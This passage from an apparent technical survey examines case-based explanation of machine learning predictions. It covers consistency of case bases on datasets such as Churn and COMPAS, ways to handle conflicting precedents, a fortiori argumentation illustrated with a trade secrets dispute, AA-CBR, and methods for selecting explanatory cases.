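The biggest change is on Churn, where regression raised consistency from 59.2 to 95.6 per cent. It also raised the number of landmarks from 1,259 to 6,009 of the 7,010 cases. A landmark is a case whose outcome no other case forces, so the share of customers whose outcome another precedent supports fell from 82 to 14 per cent. Van Woerkom and his colleagues take the higher consistency as a sign that regression is the better method, but the conflicts disappeared largely because precedents forced far fewer outcomes.

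Taken to the extreme, this would make consistency useless as a measure. If a builder added each customer's account number as a feature and left the numbers unranked, no two cases would be comparable. The case base would be 100 per cent consistent and every case would be a landmark, but no precedent would settle a new case.

Overlapping features may explain what happened on Churn. The data include each customer's length of stay, monthly charge and total charged so far, which is roughly the product of the first two. If the regression associates both a shorter stay and a higher total with cancelling, a precedent can only force "cancels" for customers who stayed for less time but were charged more in total, and there will be few of those. A builder should check for features that nearly repeat each other before trusting a jump in consistency.

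The trade-off was milder on other datasets. On Admission, consistency rose by 11 points, while the share of applicants whose outcome was forced by another case fell from 92 to 82 per cent. On Mushroom, regression removed every conflict, and the number of landmarks stayed at 23.

Consistency also depends on the size of the case base, because adding cases can create conflicts but never resolves them. Prakken and Ratsma found that a random sample of 500 Churn cases was 84.2 per cent consistent, but the full set was only 48.4 per cent consistent. A builder therefore can't use this percentage alone to compare case bases of different sizes.

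Their 48.4 per cent is well below the 59.2 per cent in the table, although both figures come from correlation. Van Woerkom and his colleagues attribute the gap to duplicates, which Prakken and Ratsma had kept. But duplicates account for only a fraction of a percentage point, because the two versions differ by just 22 rows and deleting a copy doesn't change whether the remaining case conflicts with others. The two programs probably coded or ordered some features differently. A consistency figure means little unless the paper reporting it also gives the directions used.

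### When a feature has no direction

In the welfare data, distance has no single direction of effect, but the statistical methods assign it one anyway. The data describe a fictional benefit for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital. The hospital must be less than 50 units of distance away if the spouse is an in-patient and at least 50 away if the spouse is an out-patient, so a greater distance helps some claimants and hurts others. Correlation gave distance a coefficient of 0.001 and regression gave it −0.01. Both are practically zero, but only the sign determines the ordering, so the two case bases ordered distance in opposite ways. Consistency was 71.1 per cent with correlation and 48.5 per cent with regression, a difference that van Woerkom and his colleagues attribute to chance.

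They also tested a version with only age, sex, type of patient and distance. Its overall consistency was about two-thirds. Of the cases where the claimant did not qualify, 86.4 per cent were consistent, but none of the cases where the claimant did qualify were, because a single refused claim forced refusal for every possible claimant. A builder should therefore report consistency separately for each outcome, and treat a coefficient near zero as a warning that a feature may have no direction.

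When van Woerkom and his colleagues removed distance, type of patient and sex, and relabelled the cases by a rule that ignored those features, consistency rose to 100 per cent. Without the relabelling, removing the features could only have added conflicts. In a real application, where the outcomes do depend on these features, it would be better to merge them into features with a clear direction, such as "the hospital is at a qualifying distance" and "the claimant has reached pension age". The original rule would then also produce a fully consistent case base.

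They then used the consistent version to show how a program can fill gaps in a case base. The program searches for a set of facts that no precedent settles, looks up its outcome under the rule, adds it as a new case and repeats. Here this produced a consistent and complete case base with 19 landmarks. An explainer could do the same by taking the outcomes from the model, though it should tell users that the added precedents are invented. The search may never end. For example, if neither age nor the number of prior offences has an upper limit, there is always another gap to fill. Capping either one makes a complete case base possible.

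### Why COMPAS fits so badly

Only 473 of the 5,873 COMPAS cases, or 8.1 per cent, are consistent. Both statistical methods gave the same direction for each feature, and the directions are plausible. Being younger, being male, facing a felony charge, having more prior offences and having spent longer in jail or custody all favour "will reoffend". The inconsistency comes from a few very unusual people.

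One is a 23-year-old man charged with a felony, with 11 prior offences and 70 days in jail, who did not reoffend. Most people in the data look less likely to reoffend than he does, so his case forces "will not reoffend" for 4,036 of them, including 1,765 who did reoffend. The other is a 49-year-old woman charged with a misdemeanour, with no prior offences and no time in jail, who did reoffend. Her case forces "will reoffend" for 2,700 people who did and 2,296 who did not.

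These precedents apply to a great many people but barely help predict who will reoffend. Of the people for whom the woman's case forces "will reoffend", 54 per cent did so, compared with 51 per cent of everyone in the cleaned data. An explainer could still cite her case against thousands of defendants, and the argument would look as strong as any other a fortiori argument.

Better directions would not have solved the problem. When van Woerkom and his colleagues kept only age and prior offences, 4.2 per cent of the resulting 1,342 cases were consistent. Those cases contain only 907 different combinations of age and prior offences, so 435 combinations must appear with both outcomes. The 870 cases with these combinations conflict whatever the directions, so consistency could not have exceeded about 35 per cent.

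To test whether the labels caused the inconsistency, they replaced the labels with the output of a simple rule that other researchers had extracted from the COMPAS data. The rule predicts reoffending for anyone aged 18 to 20, anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. With the new labels, the same combinations of age and prior offences were 100 per cent consistent and had six landmarks.

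Van Woerkom and his colleagues conclude that reoffending itself does not follow precedent. If a middle-aged woman with a clean record commits another crime, that doesn't affect what anyone else will do. But if an assessor judges someone to be high-risk, we expect that assessor to judge worse cases at least as harshly. This distinction between outcomes and judgments is convincing, but the experiment gives it only limited support. Under the rule, being younger or having more prior offences never lowers a person's predicted risk, so its output was bound to be consistent. Real assessors may be much less consistent, as COMPAS was, with raw scores that were 0 per cent consistent.

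They also describe consistency as a measure of how well a straight line can separate the two outcomes, but this is too strict, because consistency only requires that making a case stronger for its outcome on any feature never reverses that outcome. No straight line can separate the outcomes in the relabelled data. A 20-year-old with no prior offences counts as a future reoffender and a 21-year-old with one does not, so the line would have to give one year of age more weight than one prior offence. But a 68-year-old with four prior offences counts as a future reoffender and a 24-year-old with three does not, so the same line would also have to give one prior offence more weight than 44 years of age.

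A surprising consistency figure can also expose a fault in the data. COMPAS combines its risk scores into a recommended level of supervision from 1 to 4. Van Woerkom found that these recommendations were 81 per cent consistent with the raw scores but 100 per cent consistent with the decile scores, which sort the raw scores into ten bands. His proof implies that banding should not raise consistency. He traced the contradiction to pairs of people in which the one with the lower raw score was in the higher band, such as a person with 0.11 in band 8 and another with 0.14 in band 7. That can only happen if COMPAS compared the two people with different reference populations.

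Van Woerkom reconstructed at least three such populations for the general reoffending score, some more than 99.5 per cent male. Many studies had compared decile scores across the whole data set as if they shared one scale. A case base built on these scores would contain a fortiori arguments between people whose scores aren't comparable.

### What to do with conflicting cases

Prakken and Ratsma expect most realistic data to contain conflicts, because of badly recorded features, missing information or features that interact. Deleting the cases with the most conflicts can restore consistency while removing fairly few cases. In the full Churn data, more than half the cases were inconsistent, but removing 798 cases, 11.35 per cent of the total, ended every conflict. Admission needed 16 removals out of 500 cases, and Mushroom 26 out of 8,124. The numbers are low because a few exceptional cases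 conflict with many ordinary ones.

A program can find the smallest set of cases to delete. Conflicts only link cases with opposite outcomes, so this is a standard matching problem that can be solved quickly. For COMPAS with two features, at least 435 of the 1,342 cases would have to be deleted, because every combination that appears with both outcomes must lose all its cases with one outcome or the other. However, the deleted cases are not necessarily the mistaken ones.

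Deleting a case is defensible when evidence besides the conflict itself counts against it. Landmarks are the natural cases to check, and the COMPAS data has only 88, so a person could compare each one with its original file. If the label is a clerical error, the builder should correct the label or delete the case. If the file records a circumstance that the table omits, adding it as a feature is better, because that resolves the conflict and also improves the other comparisons. This should work on data like Mushroom, where a species is either edible or not, so a conflict points to a fault in the description, the label or the directions.

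Deletion is much harder to defend when the cases are human decisions. Suppose a university admitted one applicant and refused another who scored better on every feature. Deleting either case makes the case base look fair and removes the evidence the refused applicant would need for a complaint. On Churn, a conflict may mean only that two customers wanted different things from their phone company. Deleting one of the cases makes the remaining precedents seem to determine an outcome that the full data leave open. A builder who deletes cases should publish how many and why, and let the explainer search the deleted cases for counterexamples.

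The alternative is to keep the conflicts and disclose them. Prakken and Ratsma recommend telling users when a focus case is inconsistent, partly because their classifier was less accurate on such cases. They also suggest showing cases with the opposite outcome, even when the explanation doesn't require them.

Some methods give precedents different weights. *Justifications derived from inconsistent case bases using authoritativeness* (Peters, Bex and Prakken, 2022) rates each precedent by how well the rest of the case base supports it. The case of the 49-year-old woman would score poorly, because nearly half of the people for whom it forces an outcome had the opposite outcome. Weighting keeps every case available, but it favours the majority, so it can still obscure a justified exception.

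*Monotonicity and Noise-Tolerance in Case-Based Reasoning* (2021) is more selective, for a related method that argues from cases. It keeps only cases that are "surprising", meaning that the other cases would have led to a different prediction, and "sufficient", meaning that adding the case corrects that prediction. This is a principled way to shrink a noisy case base, although a mislabelled case can also be surprising.

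Legal theorists have extended Horty's reason model so that even precedents that contradict each other can bind later courts. *An Argumentative Explanation Framework for Generalized Reason Model with Inconsistent Precedents* (Fungwacharakorn, Bourgne and Satoh, 2025) presents a way to explain decisions under the extended model. This method suits legal databases better than ordinary training data, whose labels come without reasons.

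A builder can also use a model's earlier predictions as precedents instead of the recorded outcomes, which requires no labelled data. Peters, Bex and Prakken tested this version of their method in *Model- and data-agnostic justifications with A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation* (2023). Any remaining conflict then comes from the model or the case descriptions, not from the labels. But if past loan officers disagreed about similar applicants, the precedents no longer show it. Storing both the recorded outcome and the prediction for each case preserves that disagreement and lets the explainer show which of the two a precedent is based on.

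## Defending a precedent that does not fully match

Suppose the bank in the loan example had no record of applicants B and C. The only refused applicant left to cite would be A, who earned £1,000 less than the focus applicant and matched her on everything else. A's refusal would not force the bank to refuse the focus applicant, because her higher income is a relevant difference. The bank could still cite A, but it would have to add that £1,000 of income makes no difference here, and the focus applicant could dispute that.

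A fortiori case-based argumentation (AF-CBA) produces explanations of this kind. Prakken and Ratsma's *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation* presents the method, which was given this name later. A program finds a precedent for the model's prediction, works out every objection to it and answers each one. The answers are the assumptions a user must accept for the precedent to support the prediction.

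### The moves

The program plays both sides of a debate. One player, the proponent, defends the predicted outcome, and the other, the opponent, challenges it. They take turns, and a player with no move left loses. There are five moves:

1. Cite a best precedent. The proponent opens with a past case that has the predicted outcome. It counts as a best precedent if no other case with that outcome has only some of its relevant differences.
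2. Distinguish the precedent. The opponent lists the features on which the focus case is weaker.
3. Cite a counterexample. The opponent points to a past case with the other outcome.
4. Compensate. The proponent answers the list of differences by claiming that the focus case's advantages over the precedent outweigh them.
5. Transform the precedent. The proponent answers a counterexample by rewriting the first precedent in line with the compensation claims, so that it no longer has any relevant differences from the focus case.

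If the first precedent has no relevant differences, the opponent can't distinguish it and can reply only with a counterexample that also has no relevant differences. Such a counterexample exists only if the case base forces both outcomes. If the first precedent does have relevant differences, the opponent can cite any past case with the other outcome as a counterexample. The proponent can't answer by repeating the first citation, because the opponent could reply with the same counterexample again, so the fifth move is needed.

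The opponent often has several possible replies, so a complete explanation is a tree that contains an answer to each of them. Prakken and Ratsma built the game on Phan Minh Dung's theory of abstract argumentation, which represents a debate as a set of arguments and the attacks between them. In this theory, the grounded extension is the set you get by starting with the arguments that nothing attacks and repeatedly adding those that the set defends, until there are none left to add. A precedent belongs to the grounded extension exactly when the proponent can win a game that starts with that precedent.

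### A trade secrets dispute, argued to the end

Prakken and Ratsma illustrate the moves with a small trade secrets dispute. The predicted outcome is a win for the plaintiff, the company whose secret got out.

| | Helps | Case 1 | Case 2 | Focus case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant deceived the plaintiff | Plaintiff | Yes | No | No |
| Defendant bribed an employee | Plaintiff | No | Yes | Yes |
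| Plaintiff took security measures | Plaintiff | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information obtainable elsewhere | Defendant | Yes | Yes | No |
| Product can be reverse-engineered | Defendant | No | No | Yes |
| Plaintiff disclosed the secret to outsiders | Defendant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Winner | | Plaintiff | Defendant | Plaintiff (predicted) |

Neither precedent settles the dispute. The focus case differs from Case 1 in two relevant ways, since it involves no deception and its product can be reverse-engineered. Case 2 doesn't force a win for the defendant, because the plaintiff in the focus case took security measures and the information was not obtainable elsewhere.

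The proponent cites case 1, the only precedent the plaintiff won. The opponent has three possible replies.

The first difference is that nobody deceived this plaintiff. The proponent answers that the defendant bribed an employee, and that bribery can take the place of deception because both are dishonest ways to get a secret. The proponent could also answer that the information was not obtainable elsewhere, so the defendant has lost an advantage too and the missing deception matters less.

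The second reply is that this product can be reverse-engineered. The proponent answers that case 1 had a similar fact, because the information was obtainable elsewhere, and the plaintiff still won. The proponent could instead claim that the bribe outweighs the new fact. Prakken and Ratsma suggest that claims like this could rest on a legal value, such as putting honesty above economic competition.

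The third reply is to cite case 2, and the proponent responds by transforming case 1. Replacing deception with bribery gives a case with bribery, security measures, disclosure and information obtainable elsewhere. Then replacing "obtainable elsewhere" with "can be reverse-engineered" gives the exact facts of the focus case, with the plaintiff as the winner. If this were a real precedent, it would force the predicted outcome.

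The finished dialogue tells a user that case 1 supports the prediction on two assumptions:

- Bribing an employee counts against the defendant at least as much as deceiving the plaintiff.
- The chance to reverse-engineer the product helps the defendant no more than the information being obtainable elsewhere.

A trade secrets lawyer can dispute either one without knowing anything about machine learning.

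The assumptions still need to be checked against each other. The rules let the proponent use the bribe twice, once in place of the deception and once to outweigh the reverse-engineering, although one bribe may not be enough for both. The second assumption also affects case 2. If reverse-engineering and availability elsewhere count the same, case 2 differs from the focus case only in the security measures, so the dispute depends entirely on them. This never comes up in the dialogue, because only the proponent may downplay differences.

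When features come in degrees, a single compensation move replaces these separate answers. Suppose the plaintiff in case 1 restricted visitors' entry and told 20 outsiders, while the plaintiff in the focus case only controlled access to the premises and told 10. The focus case is now weaker on deception, security and reverse-engineering, but stronger on bribery, the number of outsiders and availability elsewhere. The proponent claims that some or all of these three advantages outweigh the three disadvantages. The proponent thus avoids counting the bribe twice, but no longer explains why one fact makes up for another.

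The program transforms the precedent by giving it the focus case's values on every feature named in the claim. It must copy the advantages as well as the disadvantages, because copying only the disadvantages would produce a precedent in which the plaintiff won although the defendant had neither deceived nor bribed anyone. That is a much stronger assumption than the proponent needs.

### Why the defence never fails

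The rules allow the compensating set to be empty, so the proponent can always reply that the listed disadvantages don't matter, even if the focus case has no advantages to offset them. This reply ends the line of argument because the opponent has no move against a compensation claim. It also lets the proponent transform the precedent to answer any counterexample. The proponent therefore wins every game, as long as the case base contains at least one precedent for the predicted outcome. Prakken and Ratsma call this property explanation completeness.

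A win is therefore no evidence that the prediction is right. Suppose the bank's model had approved the focus applicant in the original loan example. The proponent could cite case D, the approved applicant who earned £8,000 more, and declare the difference irrelevant. The opponent could cite case B, a stronger application that the bank refused. The proponent would reply with a transformed version of D, an imaginary approved applicant with an income of £30,000. But adding that applicant to the case base would make it inconsistent, because B was stronger on every feature and was refused. Prakken and Ratsma concede that such a justification is weak, but it shows the user that the approval contradicts a precedent.

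A program should therefore show which of these situations applies instead of just reporting a successful defence:

- If the case base forces only the predicted outcome, the precedent is enough.
- If it forces neither outcome, the user has to judge the compensation claims.
- If it forces only the opposite outcome, the prediction contradicts a precedent.
- If it forces both outcomes, the user should see a precedent for each.

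A claim of compensation can also sound substantial but be empty. In an invented example from Peters and colleagues (2023), a proponent defends the prediction that a phone customer, Charlie, will stay with his provider by citing Alice, who stayed. Alice received a gift and Charlie did not, but the proponent answers that Charlie attended a company event. According to the paper's table, Alice attended it too, and the two customers differ only in the gift. Charlie has no advantage over Alice, so the proponent can only argue that the gift doesn't matter. A program should accept a feature as compensation only if the focus case is stronger on it.

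### Tests on three data sets

Prakken and Ratsma tested the method on the Mushroom, Churn and Admission data. They took each case in turn as the focus case and used all the others as precedents. They call an explanation trivial if the cited precedent has no relevant differences from the focus case, so that the proponent has nothing to compensate for.

| | Mushroom | Churn | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|
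| Best precedents per focus case, 500 cases | 26.3 | 9.2 | 105.9 |
| Best precedents per focus case, full data | 82.4 | 76.7 | 105.9 |
| Trivial explanations, 500 cases | 77.0% | 62.2% | 92.0% |
| Trivial explanations, full data | 99.8% | 91.5% | 92.0% |

With around 80 or 100 equally good precedents, choosing one is close to arbitrary. This matters most when the precedents differ from the new case in relevant ways, since each may need different assumptions. If a program cites the first one it finds, its explanation for one customer could depend on the assumption that a cheaper contract makes up for a shorter membership, while its explanation for a nearly identical customer depends on a different one. In the full data, such non-trivial cases averaged 9 best precedents in Mushroom, 19 in Churn and 6 in Admission.

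Prakken and Ratsma regard the high share of trivial explanations as a drawback because such explanations leave most of the method unused. For the person receiving the explanation, though, a precedent with no relevant differences is the best one available, as long as the case base doesn't also force the opposite outcome. It often does in the full Churn data, where more than half the cases are inconsistent. The customers in those cases also had a precedent with no relevant differences for the wrong outcome.

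They also trained classifiers and compared correct predictions with incorrect ones. On Admission, 95.09 per cent of correct predictions had a trivial explanation, against 68.75 per cent of incorrect ones. The lack of a forcing precedent was therefore about six times as common among errors as among correct predictions, which made it a useful warning sign. But the model was seldom wrong on Admission, so most applicants without a forcing precedent had still received a correct prediction. The figure for errors also rests on a few dozen applicants at most.

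The shares rose from 75.55 and 59.34 per cent on a sample of 500 Churn cases to 96.88 and 93.51 per cent on the full Churn data. With thousands of inconsistent precedents to choose from, the program could find, for nearly every error, one that had no relevant differences. The larger case base therefore made the explanations look stronger but less useful for revealing mistakes.

Empty compensation was rarely necessary. In the samples of 500, every best precedent needed it for only one focus case, a mushroom. Some of the best precedents needed it for another 60 mushrooms, 15 phone customers and one applicant. But these numbers are low because the rule was generous. In *Justification in Case-Based Reasoning*, van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues point out that the experiments allowed every compensation, so any advantage could make up for any set of disadvantages.

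One of Prakken and Ratsma's sample explanations shows what this permits. The model predicted that a customer would stay, and the precedent was a customer who had stayed. The focus customer had been a member for three months less and had paid $21 less in total, both of which made staying less likely. Four other differences made staying more likely: he was male, had a partner on the contract, paid $7 less a month and used an automatic bank transfer. The explanation relies on the second list outweighing the first but gives no reason why it does. Being male is on the list because of a correlation in the data, which may not be clear to the user.

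Explanations can also be too long. For a poisonous mushroom, the program produced a table of 21 features, although the mushroom and its precedent differed on only four. Listing those four and stating that the rest were identical would have conveyed the same comparison.

### Choosing among the best precedents

A quirk in the definition partly explains the large number of best precedents. When the program compares two sets of relevant differences, it compares the precedents' values as well as the names of the features. Suppose the focus case is a 40-year-old with two prior offences whom a model rates as high-risk. One high-risk precedent is a 50-year-old with three prior offences, and another is a 30-year-old with four. The first has a relevant difference only in prior offences, while the second has relevant differences in both prior offences and age. Yet both count as best precedents, because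 the second one's list contains "four prior offences" rather than "three prior offences".

Van Woerkom and colleagues therefore propose choosing the precedents with the fewest features on which the focus case is weaker, breaking ties in favour of those with the most features identical to the focus case. This cut the average number of best precedents to 5.6 for Mushroom, 2.1 for Churn and 2.6 for Admission. They acknowledge that this definition is still somewhat ad hoc.

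Counting features ignores the size of the differences, so a precedent with one huge difference ranks above one with two tiny ones. The preference for identical features also affects which precedent is used in an a fortiori argument. In the loan example, both B and C force the refusal, but the new definition always selects C, who matches the applicant on income and debt, over B, who had a better application in every respect. C's case is easier to understand, but B's makes a more striking argument. A builder who prefers striking arguments can drop the second criterion when a precedent has no relevant differences.

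### Where compensation comes from

Prakken and Ratsma deliberately left open which advantages can compensate for which disadvantages. Van Woerkom and colleagues proved that the proponent can win with a given precedent exactly when the precedent forces the outcome or the focus case's better values compensate for its worse ones. A program can therefore check this condition directly instead of running the debate. They call the result a justification relation, which extends forcing to precedents that support an outcome only with further assumptions.

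They also discuss rules that such a relation might follow. If some advantages compensate for a set of disadvantages, then adding advantages or removing a disadvantage should not undo this. A third rule lets a program combine compensations, so that if one advantage makes up for a first disadvantage and another makes up for a second, together they make up for both. The first two rules are hard to object to, but the third needs a safeguard, because as stated it would again allow one bribe to make up for two separate weaknesses.

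Compensation should also depend on the size of the gap between the two cases. For example, a high-risk precedent might be aged 45 with four prior offences, and the focus case aged 50 with five. The five-year gap may be too small to matter, especially given the extra offence. But a rule that uses only the focus case's values, such as "five prior offences make up for being 50", would also apply if the precedent were aged 20, a gap of 30 years. Van Woerkom and colleagues conclude that the rule must take both cases' values into account.

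*Justifying Black-Box Predictions with Domain Knowledge* (Peters, Bex and Prakken, 2025) bases compensation on preferences between sets of features. In its example, a model predicts whether an attack was terrorism. More casualties point towards terrorism, and more sophisticated weapons point away from it. The precedent is a terrorist attack with five casualties and a simple weapon, and the focus case has ten casualties and a sophisticated weapon. An expert might hold that casualties outweigh weapons when there are at least four. The expert can add an exception for extremely sophisticated weapons, and an exception to that exception for attacks with at least 30 casualties. The program represents the preference and each exception as an argument, so a user can see why it allowed the compensation and where to object.

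This also makes empty compensation more informative. An expert could say that, for attacks in Belfast in 1969, neither the number of casualties nor the type of weapon matters. The focus case still has no advantage over the precedent to offset its disadvantages, but the user gets a specific reason to ignore them.

Experts may not have such preferences ready, so Peters and colleagues also derive them from data. First, a program called RIPPER learns a set of if-then rules that predict the outcome. For each rule, the method then selects the past cases that meet the rule's conditions and measures how much each feature influences the black-box model's predictions for them. It does this with SHAP, a technique that divides the credit for a prediction among the features. Let *I*(*A*) be the average over these cases of the total squared SHAP values of the features in set *A*. The method prefers *A*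 to *B* under the rule's conditions if

(*I*(*A*) − *I*(*B*)) / *I*(*B*) > *δ*,

where *δ* is a threshold that the builder chooses. If *δ* is 2, *A* must be more than three times as important as *B*. Strongly correlated features in *A* could inflate its total, so a further argument can block the preference in that case.

The advantage of this method is that the preferences come from the model whose predictions need explaining. But there can be far too many preferences for anyone to review. When the program learned to predict which terrorist attacks were suicide attacks, using records since 1997, it produced 56 rules, which allowed for up to 115,192 preferences.

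A more basic problem is that the average importance of two features doesn't determine how much of one makes up for a given amount of the other. If income is on average four times as important as debt in a loan model, the method will let income outweigh debt. It could then successfully defend the approval of an applicant who earns £1 more than an approved precedent but owes £50,000 more. The conditions don't prevent this because they restrict the focus case's values and not the gap between the two cases, which is the problem van Woerkom and colleagues had identified.

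For some models, a builder can calculate directly how much of one feature offsets a difference in another. With the COMPAS regression weights given earlier, one more recent offence makes up for three extra years of age, but not for four. For a black box, the builder can run the transformed precedent through the model. If the model still gives the predicted outcome, the named advantages offset the disadvantages in that case. This test adds nothing when the transformed precedent is identical to the focus case, as in the trade secrets example, because the model's prediction is already known.

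The choice of preferences can matter more than whether the program allows empty compensation. When Peters and colleagues tested AF-CBA as a classifier in 2026, they removed empty compensation, so the program could fail to defend an outcome. They compared the rule-based preferences with a simpler version that measures importance once over the whole case base. On Churn, the program could defend both outcomes for 16 per cent of customers with the rule-based preferences and 81 per cent with the simpler ones. With the rule-based preferences, it could defend neither outcome for about 13 per cent. Peters and colleagues consider such failures informative because they show that the precedents do not support a decision either way. On COMPAS, the program could defend both outcomes for 86 per cent of people even with the rule-based preferences, because most COMPAS cases are inconsistent and stricter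 rules for compensation can't help when precedents already force both outcomes.

### General cases and exceptions

AA-CBR (abstract argumentation for case-based reasoning), the method of Čyras and colleagues that inspired AF-CBA, has neither feature directions nor compensation. In its original form, it describes each case by a set of yes-or-no features and treats specific cases as exceptions to general ones. The builder chooses a default outcome, which applies when nothing else is known. A past case attacks a more general one if it has all the same features, at least one more, and the opposite outcome, unless another case with the attacker's outcome lies between them in specificity. The program discards every past case with a feature that the focus case lacks. It predicts the default outcome if the default is in the grounded extension of what remains, and the other outcome if not.

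This approach can handle the jogging example, which the result model cannot. The default is to go jogging. Someone stayed at home on a hot day and on a rainy day, but went jogging on a day that was both hot and rainy. On the next hot, rainy day, the third case attacks the other two and nothing attacks it, so the default stands.

Without feature directions, AA-CBR can't make a fortiori arguments. Suppose a bank approved an applicant with a steady job, a missed payment and no savings. A new applicant also has a steady job and a missed payment, but she has savings. The precedent strongly supports approving her, but AA-CBR discards it because she lacks the feature "no savings". Prakken and Ratsma raise this objection with an abstract example, and their trade secrets dispute shows the same effect. If the default is a win for the plaintiff, the opponent cites case 2, and the program dismisses it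 because the information in the focus case was not obtainable elsewhere. If the default is a win for the defendant, the explanation consists only of the focus case. Case 1, the precedent that the plaintiff won, does not appear in either explanation.

AA-CBR also misses much of the unfairness that AF-CBA can detect. It treats two cases as contradictory only if they have the same features and opposite outcomes, so it finds no contradiction when a bank refuses a stronger applicant and approves a weaker one.

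Incomes and ages have to be turned into yes-or-no features before AA-CBR can use them. In *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning*, Paulino-Passos and Toni (2023) take these features from the splits in a decision tree, such as "aged 21 or under". When past cases with the same features had different outcomes, keeping only the majority outcome worked best. With that approach, AA-CBR was 66.3 per cent accurate on COMPAS, compared with 67.5 per cent for an ordinary decision tree. On a welfare data set, the figures were 99.5 and 99.6 per cent.

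For COMPAS, the whole AA-CBR model averaged about 13 nodes, compared with 143 for the decision tree, which made it easier to inspect as a whole, although the trees varied enormously in size. AA-CBR's explanations of single predictions were longer than the tree's, with about 12 nodes against 6, because the same past case can appear in several branches of the debate. *Preference-Based Abstract Argumentation for Case-Based Reasoning* (Gould, Paulino-Passos et al., 2024) extends the method to let users rank different ways of comparing cases by priority.

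*Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation* (De Olim Gaul, Gould and colleagues, 2025) applies AA-CBR to images. A neural network picks out the objects in a picture and labels their shape, size, colour and material, and AA-CBR then uses these labels as features. In a simplified example, the default is class 0. A past image with a large cylinder belongs to class 1, and one with a large cylinder and a large cube belongs to class 0. A new image with both objects therefore goes into class 0. The program ignores past images that contain a small sphere, because the new image has none.

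They tested the AA-CBR system on artificial scenes designed to mislead classifiers. In one data set with three classes, any image with a large cube and a large cylinder belongs to the first class. All the large cubes of that class are grey in the training images but can have any colour in the test images. The system was 75.1 per cent accurate on the test images, compared with 48.7 per cent for a standard image classifier. A rival system that also combines object recognition with a separate reasoning step reached 82.4 per cent, down from 98.9 per cent on images with the misleading colours. The AA-CBR system had scored 75.6 per cent on those images, so it seems to have relied less on the colour. On a harder version with six classes, it reached 62.9 per cent, against 91.3 per cent for the rival.

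To keep this system's case base small and filter out recognition errors, de Olim Gaul and colleagues grouped similar training images and used the centre of each group as a precedent, instead of an actual image. An explanation may therefore cite a combination of objects that never appeared in any picture, and a user who asks to see the precedent can't check it against a real image.

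## Choosing a same-outcome case for an "even if" explanation

Once a program has found several dozen precedents for a prediction, it still has to choose one to show. The most similar case often makes a weak argument, like case A in the loan example. Aryal and Keane give the example of a hospital patient whom a program classifies as fit to go home despite a moderate temperature. A doctor who doubts this will learn little from a past patient who went home with the same temperature, because she can doubt that decision too. The case of a past patient who went home with a much higher temperature addresses her worry directly.

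That patient lies between the new patient and the decision boundary, where the decision changes from "send home" to "keep in". If the model's decisions follow the feature directions and a weaker case has not crossed the boundary, the new patient can't have crossed it either. But a case can also be near the boundary for unrelated reasons. A patient with a normal temperature and poor breathing may also be a borderline discharge, but her case won't reassure a doctor worried about fever.

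### Ranking cases by how well they explain

The method of Doyle and colleagues predicts the outcome, collects the nearest neighbours that have this outcome, and re-ranks them by their explanation utility:

Utility(*q*, *x*, *c*) = Σ *w*(*f*) × *ξ*(*q*(*f*), *x*(*f*), *c*), summed over all features *f*.

Here *q* is the focus case, *x* a past case, *c* the predicted outcome and *w*(*f*) the weight of feature *f*. The function *ξ* scores how much the difference between *q* and *x* on *f* helps the explanation. A domain expert draws a curve of *ξ* for each feature and outcome. If the prediction is "over the limit", the curve for units of alcohol is high for past drinkers who drank less than the person in the focus case and low for those who drank more. It declines gently for people who drank far less, because experts find very remote cases less convincing.

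The loan example shows how this changes the ranking. The focus applicant earns £30,000, owes £8,000, wants to borrow £20,000 and faces a refusal. The table adds a fifth past applicant, E, whom the bank also refused. Each feature's similarity is 1 minus the difference between the two applicants divided by the feature's range, and the overall similarity is the average over the three features. The ranges are £40,000 for income, £10,000 for debt and £20,000 for the loan amount.

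Suppose a feature scores 0.5 if the two cases have the same value. The score rises steadily as the past case gets weaker for refusal, reaching 1 at a difference of a quarter of the range, then drops to 0.9 at half the range. It falls below 0.5 at the same rate as the past case gets stronger for refusal. All features have equal weight, so the utility is the average of their scores.

| Refused applicant | Income | Debt | Amount | Similarity to focus case | Utility | Similarity to D |
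|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £29,000 | £8,000 | £20,000 | 0.99 | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| B | £36,000 | £6,000 | £18,000 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| C | £30,000 | £8,000 | £10,000 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| E | £37,000 | £9,000 | £14,000 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.86 |

B, for instance, scores 0.8 for income, 0.9 for debt and 0.7 for the amount, an average of 0.80. A drops from first place to last and B takes the lead, as it should. But E now ranks above C, although C forces the refusal and E does not. E owed £1,000 more than the focus applicant, who can reply that the bank refused E because of that extra debt. Because utility is a sum, E's higher income and smaller request make up for the debt, though nobody has argued that they should. A builder who wants a fortiori arguments should first discard every precedent with a relevant difference, then rank the rest by utility.

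Drawing the curves also takes work, since an expert may have to draw *m* × *n* of them for *m* features and *n* outcomes. Aryal and Keane report that Doyle's team had to redefine its curves halfway through one user study. The team was building a system for bronchiolitis, a viral infection in young children, and a hospital in Bakersfield, California, used it for a season. Doyle's thesis, *A Knowledge-Light Mechanism for Explanation in Case-Based Reasoning*, describes a useful addition to the system, a short generated text that explained why the chosen case was suitable and sometimes pointed out where it was not. For E, such a text would mention the extra debt.

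### Learning the directions from a local model

A program can estimate feature directions without an expert. Nugent and Cunningham fit a linear model around the focus case, and the sign of each feature's coefficient shows whether raising that feature would raise or lower the prediction at that point. This helps with features that have no fixed direction. In their example, blood alcohol keeps rising for a while after the last drink and then falls, so an extra half-hour raises the reading early on and lowers it later. The sign is reliable only near the focus case. It reverses on the other side of the peak, so an a fortiori argument fails if its precedent lies there.

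Nugent, Doyle and Cunningham's *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation* (2009) uses a local logistic regression to estimate the probability of each outcome. From the neighbours that share the focus case's outcome, the program picks the one with the lowest estimated probability of that outcome. This finds a borderline case without hand-drawn curves, but the probability combines all the features, so it can favour a case like E, as utility does.

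Aryal and Keane say people were more satisfied with these cases than with nearest neighbours, and more confident in them. They later listed this study among those with design flaws, along with the 2004 test that relied on a single expert.

### KLEOR

Cummins and Bridge (2006), in *KLEOR*, replaced the curves with a simpler idea. The boundary must lie somewhere between the focus case and its nearest unlike neighbour, the most similar case with the other outcome, so a good explanation should lie there too. Their program needs only the similarity measure that the classifier already uses. It comes in three versions, each of which considers only cases with the predicted outcome:

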